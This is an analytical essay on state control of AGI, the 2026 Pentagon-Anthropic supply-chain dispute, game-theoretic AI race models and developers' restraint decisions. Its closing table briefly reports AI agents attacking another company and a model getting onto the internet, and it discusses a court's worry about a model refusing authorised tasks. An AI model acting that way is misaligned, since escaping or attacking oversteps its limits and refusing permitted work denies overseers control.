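Unlike the atomic bomb, which the American government owned from the start, AGI will probably belong to a company at first. A government that wanted to decide how to use it would first have to get control of it, and most ways of doing that don't involve buying the company.

A government's mildest option is procurement, in which it pays for access and puts conditions in the contract. This works best if the government is an important customer and has other suppliers to choose from.

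It can also classify the technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. If Congress made a similar rule for AGI, a developer's researchers might need official clearance to work on their model, and the company could not sell it without permission.

Export controls stop a company from selling abroad. The company keeps its technology but depends more on customers at home, including the government. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it could restrict sales of AGI too.

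The president's emergency powers go further. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets him require companies to fill government orders first, but it is less clear whether he could use it to demand a model without its usual restrictions. Courts may also intervene, as they did when Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

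Finally, a government can take ownership of an AI company. The US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and it ran the country's railways for more than two years during and after the First World War. Full nationalisation would give a government the company's models and data centres, but the researchers could still resign. A partial stake might give it less influence over AGI than a large classified contract would.

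China's government faces fewer obstacles to taking control of a company's AGI. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and no independent court could stop the Communist Party from taking over a company. It therefore matters less in China whether a company or the state builds AGI first.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to use some of these powers against Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this in detail. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using special versions of Anthropic's model, Claude, since March 2025. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance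 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision.

In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

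On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" to national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential, but either could pressure Anthropic to give in.

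Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the defence department six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

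Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts.

| Law | Court | Decision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | Federal district court in San Francisco | Designation unlawful (27 August) |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal procurement | Federal appeals court in Washington | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. She found that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, and cannot change or shut down a model the military has installed. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the disputed restrictions were in force. Officials also kept talking to Anthropic about using Mythos after calling the company a risk, which Lin thought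 inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. But she agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The judges in Washington were interpreting a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. They had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the law depends on what a company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

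The courts' claims about the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot alter a model that the military already has, but it trains the next one, which the military may also want. The department already tests each new model before using it, which could protect it, though tests might miss a rare refusal.

The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Hegseth's ban on all business with the company has also narrowed. Government lawyers told the San Francisco court that contractors could use Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

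*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

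The best argument for the government's position is that nobody elected Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth both said the president should decide how the military fights, and most people would not want companies to choose which wars to support. Michael said Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. An officer under attack might not have time for that. But the judge found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in military decisions.

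The argument is weaker when the law is out of date. If Congress has not considered what AI makes possible, a promise to do only what is lawful might permit surveillance that voters would reject. Wanting that freedom does not prove that officials plan to abuse it, but people would have to rely on courts to protect them, and courts tend to defer to the government in wartime. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, saying that doing so would involve judges in how the military acquires AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

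Anthropic could refuse partly because it had other customers. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Freedom Bunker reports that the company was worth almost $2 trillion. As Hegseth pointed out at the February meeting, the government had other suppliers, which was part of why it could walk away. If only one company had AGI, it could bargain harder, but the government would have a much stronger reason to take control of it. In a mild example of this, the Mythos discussions, officials who had banned Anthropic's products still wanted to work with it once it had a model with unusual cyber capabilities.

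### What Washington and Beijing promise

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord has four layers of safety controls and audits, but no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. If the accord prevented a disaster, people everywhere would benefit. But audits do not determine who gets to use AGI, and with no limit on speed, the United States gives up little in its competition with China.

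The American government's broader aims are openly competitive. Its July 2025 AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*, recommends exporting American chips, models and software to allies so that they don't depend on rivals. This would give allies useful technology while bringing the United States customers and influence. The administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force and agreed with China to hold a dialogue on AI. The dialogue could make war less likely, but it is weak evidence that either government is generous, since even two entirely selfish rivals would want to avoid an accidental war.

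China's government talks more about sharing. In April 2025 Xi Jinping said that AI could be an international public good that benefits humanity, and in July Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Yet China's 2017 national AI plan aims for world leadership by 2030 and calls for closer links between civilian and military research.

China also has a selfish reason to want AI to be shared. American export controls limit its access to chips, so it gains if other countries come to see such controls as unfair. In 1946 the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, likewise wanted the United States to disarm first. So China's appeals for sharing, like the models its companies give away, are weak evidence of how it would behave in the lead.

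The American and Chinese governments have both promised things that would also help them against each other. The United States would give better evidence of its intentions if it offered its best medical AI to countries that refuse to side with it against China. China would do so if it kept releasing open-weight models after they had become the best in the world.

### Why a state might still share

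A government in the lead would still need other countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to make them. Governments that control supplies like these can ask for access to AGI in exchange. Their citizens might gain a lot, but this would not be public benefit in the narrow sense, because their countries have the power to bargain for it.

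A government in the lead might also be generous to countries it wanted to keep from siding with a rival. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, partly out of fear that poor countries would turn to communism. The recipients became richer whatever the motive. But such help goes to the countries that matter most in the rivalry, which may not be the ones that need it most.

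Fear of attack is another reason to share. Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on AGI development: protecting the facilities, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology. Threatening to retaliate is less effective against cyberattacks and sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible, and this makes sharing more valuable to the leader. A rival that expects AGI to leave it poor and helpless has less to lose by attacking than one that expects to become rich.

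But the rival has to believe the leader's promise to share. Once the leader is too strong to fear an attack, it could stop sharing, and a rival that foresees this may prefer to attack while it still can. The leader could reassure the rival by handing over things that are hard to take back, such as chips or the model itself, though these would also make the rival more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments, which could make the promise more credible.

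A powerful state also finds it easier to lead if other countries think its power is good for them. The United States built GPS for its military but lets everyone use it for free. Until 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. A government might likewise give the world a weaker version of AGI and keep the best for itself. AGI would be harder to give away than GPS, because every user takes up scarce chips, while an extra GPS user costs nothing.

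Finally, voters sometimes support helping foreigners who can offer nothing in return. In 2003 President George W. Bush started PEPFAR, a programme that has paid to treat millions of people with HIV, mostly in Africa. It is one of the best examples of a government providing public benefit in the narrow sense, and members of both parties supported it for years. But in 2025 the Trump administration cut foreign aid sharply, which disrupted some of the programme's clinics, and the patients could not vote against the politicians responsible.

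## How race models represent the incentives

A company that wants revenue and a government that wants security both have to watch how fast their rivals are moving. Game theorists study this with race models, in which developers choose between speed and safety. The models leave out most of the real world, but researchers can use them to calculate how much greed, fear or goodwill it takes to start or prevent a race.

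### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known of these models in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI is safe, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

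A team values its own safe victory at 1, another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If both have an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.4 without being overtaken. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, so trying to win would be worth just under 0.2. Letting the leader win gives the follower a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is worth 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. But if the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by cutting safety and winning.

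In general, the highest safety level the leader can afford is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Believing that it matters who comes first is a form of enmity, even if the belief is neither selfish nor hostile, so it makes the race more dangerous. In an earlier example, a victory by the better candidate was worth 90 to the world and one by the worse candidate 50. Someone who cared only about the world would then have an enmity of about 0.44, and with a lead of 0.2 the chance of disaster would be 55%. If the worse candidate's victory were worth only 10, enmity would be about 0.89 and the chance of disaster almost 78%.

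Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also works if enmity varies between teams. The leader's safety level then depends on the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to overtake. A leader could therefore be careful without being overtaken if its rival expected the leader to treat it well, even if the leader thought the rival's victory would be terrible. So a leader that wants to be safe has a selfish reason to share, or at least to convince its rivals that it will.

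The danger also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The next table gives the chance of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 1/(*ne*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
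|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together, so the leader has less room to be careful. Knowing who is ahead makes things worse, because a team that knows it is just behind can be sure of winning if it cuts safety by enough. A team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly improves its chances by cutting safety a little. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe this as an information hazard, and expect that countries would find it easier to pause if they were less sure who was ahead. Kreps suggested that a more transparent race might be safer, but she was worried about a different danger, war between confused governments. Transparency could reduce that risk while giving teams more reason to cut safety.

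### When two countries race

In the game by Abraham and colleagues used earlier to illustrate the prisoner's dilemma, *A* is the value of coming first, *B* is the value of coming second, and *c* is what each country loses if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, below 0.5, of coming first.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing, so the expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and a coordination game if it is less.

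Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. The expected gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is more than 10, so both countries accelerate. These are one country's expected payoffs:

| Its choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate | 66 | 50 |

The payoffs in this game can reflect anything a country cares about, but they do not show how much it cares about its rival. In an extension that is not in the RAND study, each country values its own payoff plus *α* times its rival's. At *α* = 0 a country is indifferent to its rival, and at *α* = 1 it cares about both countries equally.

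If its rival is holding back, a country that accelerates gains 6 and lowers its rival's payoff by 26, from 60 to 34. The country will hold back if 26*α* is more than 6, that is, if *α* is above about 0.23. So the two countries could avoid the race if each valued its rival's payoff about a quarter as much as its own. In general, a country facing a restrained rival accelerates only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*(1 + *α*)/(1 − *α*).

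If the rival is already accelerating, the same goodwill does not change a country's choice. Accelerating too raises its payoff by 16, from 34 to 50, and lowers the rival's by the same amount. The country will therefore accelerate at any *α* below 1, even if it cares 99% as much about its rival as about itself.

The reason is that one accelerating country is enough to impose the full loss of 10 on both. If the second country also accelerates, it adds no danger and regains some of the chance of winning from its rival. Concern for people outside both countries wouldn't change its decision, because its choice doesn't affect the risk they face. Even a government devoted to the public would accelerate if it valued its own victory slightly more than its rival's.

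Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If the second country's acceleration lowered each side's payoff by another 5, that country would gain 11 and its rival would lose 21. The country would then hold back if its *α* were above about 0.52, and concern for outsiders would also favor restraint. A second hasty project probably does add some danger, because it creates another system that could escape control and pushes the first project to go even faster. So the original game probably understates how much goodwill can encourage restraint once a race has begun.

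Goodwill towards a country also differs from goodwill towards its government. American leaders might care a great deal about Chinese citizens and still count the Communist Party's gains as a loss to those citizens. Their *α* could be high for the people and negative for the party, but the game cannot represent the two separately.

### How long an agreement can last

Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds, in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each round. Until it arrives, the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. As an invented example, suppose each country earns 3 per round if both hold back and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 4. The two countries agree to hold back, and each threatens to accelerate forever if the other accelerates even once. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*.

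If the other numbers stay the same and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 87 to each country and breaking it is worth about 71. If the chance is 90%, keeping it is worth about 60 and breaking it about 65. The threat of punishment works when both countries expect many more rounds, because when AGI is close, a country that cheats may win before the other can punish it.

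This result gives little reason to hope that countries will become more careful as the danger gets closer. It suggests that they should make agreements early and enforce them in a way that doesn't depend on future punishment. The threat of punishment also works only if each country can see what the other is doing, and a government in the lead has reasons to hide its activities.

### Whether a bigger catastrophe deters anyone

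Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of a severe catastrophe would not make countries stop, at least once a race has begun. If a rival's AI would ruin a country as surely as its own would, the country faces ruin whether it deploys or waits. The harm from the catastrophe then appears on both sides of the country's calculation and cancels out, however large it is. Tan finds that greater harm actually widens what he calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. He predicts that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

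Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a race between two states to build superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no chance of one. (Pausing here means putting safety first. A paused state can still win, only more slowly.) They measure the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory. If the two states are equally capable, losing is worth nothing and a small advantage in capability matters a lot, their formulas give these results:

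| Cost of catastrophe, if a safe victory is worth 1 | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 | Races whatever its rival does |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Pauses if its rival pauses, and races if its rival races |
| More than 8.9 | Pauses whatever its rival does |

Someone who thinks human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as a safe victory is good should therefore pause alone. The lower threshold also falls if losing is less bad. If the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, the states can trust each other to pause once the harm from a disaster exceeds 0.8.

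The two papers disagree because Tan assumes that waiting does nothing to protect a country from its rival's mistakes, while Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful country might win the race and so prevent them. The second assumption seems more reasonable when a country is level with its rival or ahead. If it is far behind, its caution would hardly change who wins, so the situation is closer to the one Tan assumes.

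But a country that is behind also has more reason to race. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused, and the penalty for a catastrophe is 3. Then the leader pauses and the follower races, regardless of what the other does. By racing against a paused leader, the follower raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It undercuts the idea that a long lead makes the world safer by allowing the leader to be careful, since the leader's caution may tempt the follower to take risks.

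The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is evidence that governments are worried, but not that any of them thinks the cost is above the threshold. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. Their affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, but it is a reason to check the assumptions carefully.

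A third model, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), casts doubt on Tan's result as a general rule. As Gan describes it, two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the risk of disaster. They can race for ever only if the risk is low. Keeping to a slower pace is harder when the firms can't see each other's capabilities. So a large shared danger can deter a race, depending on whether the firms can still affect the danger and can see what the others are doing.

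### Racing for something nobody wants

Firms may race even when each would prefer that nobody built AGI. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −100, and hurried development has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. But if a rival will build it with the same risk, staying out means a 60% chance of losing 100 and no chance of winning. That is worth −60, so the firm would rather build AGI itself.

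*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. In the model, firms in a more fragmented industry devote more of the same total resources to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

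In one race model, there is a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A government that limited access to chips could therefore reduce the danger in one market and increase it in another.

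Leaders who thought AGI was a terrible bet might still invest billions in it because they expected someone else to build it. A large investment therefore does not show that a company's leaders expect to profit or that they do not take the risks seriously, though people usually draw one of these conclusions. Anthropic's founders gave a reason of this kind for starting a company. The model shows that such a reason can be coherent, but it cannot be used to tell whether the people giving it are sincere.

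Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider several remedies, including mergers, rules on resources, ways for firms to commit to caution, and a careful public developer that joins the race. Each can improve welfare in some circumstances. The public developer is an exception to the worry that every new entrant makes the race worse. Mergers could slow the race, but they could also leave one company with a long lead and no competitors. People worried about misuse of AGI might consider mergers harmful overall, even if they made an accident less likely.

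### Two reasons companies go too fast

Gan separates two reasons why competing companies go faster than they would under a common rule. The first is the contest for a commercial prize. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win it, but only at its rivals' expense, so the industry as a whole gains nothing extra. The second is the *hazard externality*, the part of the catastrophe risk from a company's speed that falls on others and that the company therefore ignores. If three equal companies would all lose everything in a catastrophe, each counts only a third of the industry's expected loss from its own haste.

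Gan's main scenario again has an 18-month climb to AI that surpasses human scientists and a 75% chance of catastrophe, but now three companies are racing. The common rule sets the same research share for all three and maximises their joint payoff. Gan also removes each of the two forces separately.

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
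| The three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They compete, but each counts all the hazard it adds for the industry | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| They choose separately, but arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Delay helps because safety research continues while capability research slows down. Each extra month saves some hazard, but less and less as the companies slow further. They stop slowing when another month would save less than a certain minimum, which Gan calls a hurdle. A racing company's hurdle is

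*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a company's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to win. With three companies, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. Under a common rule the hurdle is *r*, or 0.0025, because moving every company's arrival date by the same amount doesn't change who wins the prize. A racing company therefore needs a month of delay to add 33 times as much safety as the industry would require if the companies chose together.

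Companies have enough reason to hurry even if the fastest one doesn't always win the prize. With these numbers, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

The table can overstate the contest's importance relative to the externality, because the contest's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality accounts for only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the difference to the contest.

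In this scenario, better values would reduce the risk, but removing the prize for winning would reduce it more. If all three companies took full account of the harm their haste might do to one another, but still wanted to win, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. If they remained selfish but had no prize to compete for, it would fall from 75% to 12%.

One considerate company achieves much less than a common rule would. If it adopts the rule's research share while the others remain free to choose, they slow down only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, achieving 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound everyone. That is still a large benefit from one company's decision, but the company would give up most of its chance of winning, so a board that answers to investors might not allow it.

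More competitors raise each company's hurdle. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. Gan assumes that adding a company doesn't by itself add hazard, so this increase comes entirely from faster racing. When he instead assumes that each company does add hazard, companies may devote less to research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates.

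If every company published its discoveries immediately, both forces would disappear. Nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up everyone equally, so the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies would probably publish late or keep their best work private, which would restart the race. Publishing would also give the discoveries to foreign rivals and to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

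Companies could respond to safety audits by racing harder, which would offset some of the benefit. If safety research rose from 5% to 25% of computing power, but companies also took computing power from their customers to raise capability research from 50% to 75%, the risk would fall to 53.6%. Under a common rule, the same increase in safety research would reduce the risk to 4.1%. Gan applies this argument to the White House accord, which leaves companies free to choose their own speed.

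### How much depends on the numbers

Gan based these figures on assumptions, not on the behaviour of real companies. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research. He then chose the value of *κ* that produced this share. The contest's large role follows partly from this choice, because selfishness and impatience alone could not explain such a high share and the contest therefore had to account for the rest.

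If the danger is smaller, the contest matters less and the hazard externality matters more. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule reduces the chance to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for only 44% of the difference on average. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of *κ* makes companies choose the assumed research share, because their impatience and disregard for others would already push them past it. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though these are not estimates for a race at full speed.

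The benefit of waiting also depends on safety research. If that research made no progress, delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, so racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Whether research would progress during a delay is a central disagreement between people who want a pause and people who do not. Gan assumes that researchers learn at a steady rate even when the systems they study improve slowly. If they need more advanced systems to learn anything useful, a 69-month schedule would protect people less than he calculates.

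The common rule also might not be what the public would choose. It maximises what the companies expect to receive and leaves out the customers who would wait longer for better products and the people who would die in a catastrophe. Including the customers would favour going faster, while including the potential victims would favour caution. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best one would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, so even a year's delay would not make this scenario much safer.

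### People in a laboratory race

Race models usually assume that people calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

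Only the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. For a winner who had been unsafe in every round, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept the points they had earned either way.

People behaved almost identically whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that they would be more careful at 90%. A player's general willingness to take risks did not matter either, contrary to what the researchers expected. The 10% group, added later, seems to have chosen unsafe development somewhat more often than the others.

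The rules may explain why people chose to be unsafe and why the higher risk had so little effect. If one player is safe for all nine rounds and the other is unsafe just once, the second player wins the whole prize and faces only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. In the most detailed analyses, when the race was roughly level and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds of that player switching to unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. People who chose unsafe development at the start also tended to choose it later.

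Falling behind had a less certain effect, despite the paper's title. When both players had just made safe choices, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one analysis. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and a similar analysis that left out players' first choices found no significant effect (*p* = 0.113). After a player had made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make unsafe choices.

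The imitation fits the RAND game, in which a country always wants to accelerate if its rival does. But players might have copied their rivals out of annoyance, or because they took the rival's choice as a hint about how to play. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they cannot tell whether one choice caused the next. The experiment also provides little evidence about concern for the public, because an unsafe player risked only his or her own winnings. A version in which a setback took money from bystanders would better test whether people hold back to protect others.

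### What happens after someone wins

Most race models end when AGI arrives. They assign fixed payoffs to the winner and the loser and do not model what the winner does next. In the RAND game, *B* is what AGI is worth to the country that comes second, which depends largely on whether the winner shares it, sells it or uses it as a weapon. Anyone who sets a value for *B* has therefore already assumed how the winner would behave. Sytsma's model of a leading and a following economy does continue after AGI, but it tracks how the wealth gap grows, not what the leader decides to do with its wealth.

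The models also treat each country or company as a single person with one set of goals. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run because it has to win elections. An AGI company could likewise have a cautious chief scientist, an impatient sales department and investors who want to sell their shares next year.

What competitors expect the winner to do affects how hard they race. Suppose each country in the earlier RAND example promised to give its rival 20 of the 100 if it won. Coming first would be worth 80 and coming second 40, so the expected gain from accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8. This is less than the shared cost of 10, so two entirely selfish countries could both hold back if they trusted each other to do so.

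But keeping the promise would reduce the winner's payoff by 20. The promise also works only if the rival believes it, as with a promise to share that is meant to prevent an attack. A rival that doesn't believe it will still value second place at 20, and both countries will race.

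## What developers have done when interest and benefit conflicted

Race models need a figure for how much a developer cares about everyone else, and the best evidence for that figure is what developers have already done. A decision to hold back is good evidence of concern for the public only if it meets these conditions:

- It cost the developer something.
- Rivals did not have to bear the same cost.
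- No law, customer or scandal forced it.

If a law made every company test its models for three extra months, they would all lose some sales, but none would lose customers to the others. A company that waits three months on its own gives up more. A developer's sacrifice should be measured by what it expected to lose when it decided, because a sacrifice can turn out to be profitable.

A decision that helped the developer, by contrast, is evidence of self-interest only if someone who cared solely about the public would have chosen differently. That is harder to show, because even a selfless developer may hurry if its rivals do.

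| Date | Actor | Decision | Cost to the actor | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Seek investment from Gulf states | Criticism | It needed capital to keep up |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drop its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Reputation | Pausing alone might not make AI safer |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic | Keep Mythos from the general public | Sales, part of its lead | Fear of blame for cyberattacks |
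| August 2026 | OpenAI | Pause some training for two weeks | Delays, extra computing power | Its agents had attacked another company |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Restrict Astra's cyber features | Some sales | Fear of blame for cyberattacks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Pause training for 11 days | Delays | A model had got onto the internet |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | Customers might not trust it |
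| October 2026 | Anthropic | Propose a federal law that overrides some state rules | Criticism | One national rule is easier to follow |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delay its next model by at least six weeks | Time against rivals | Good publicity |

### Models that can break into computers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous for the general public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. It gave access to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of the company's safety announcements, Amodei later said the delay was four months, from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month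 model lead".

This is probably the best evidence of public spirit from any leading developer. No law required the delay, no rival had to wait, and Anthropic helped other people repair their software when it could have kept the flaws to itself. Its refusal to let the defence department use Claude without restrictions also cost it business. But the estimate of the delay's cost comes from Amodei himself, and Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down hospitals, people would have blamed Anthropic. The company was also short of computing power, so it might not have been able to serve many more customers.

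OpenAI faced a similar choice in August. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the highest level in its own safety framework. It began releasing the model in September, but the public version refused advanced cyber requests and only a small group of testers got the full capabilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI gave up less than Anthropic had, because it could still sell Astra for everything else. Anthropic had also set a precedent, so OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had given the public the full capabilities.

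An older case suggests that restraint can end quickly. In 2021 Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA but did not release it to the public, partly because it might give false or offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about ten weeks later Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which also gave false answers. Google's caution may have been sincere, but chatbots also threatened its advertising business, which depends on people using its search engine. Once a rival had released a chatbot, Google could no longer protect that business by waiting.

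### OpenAI's pauses

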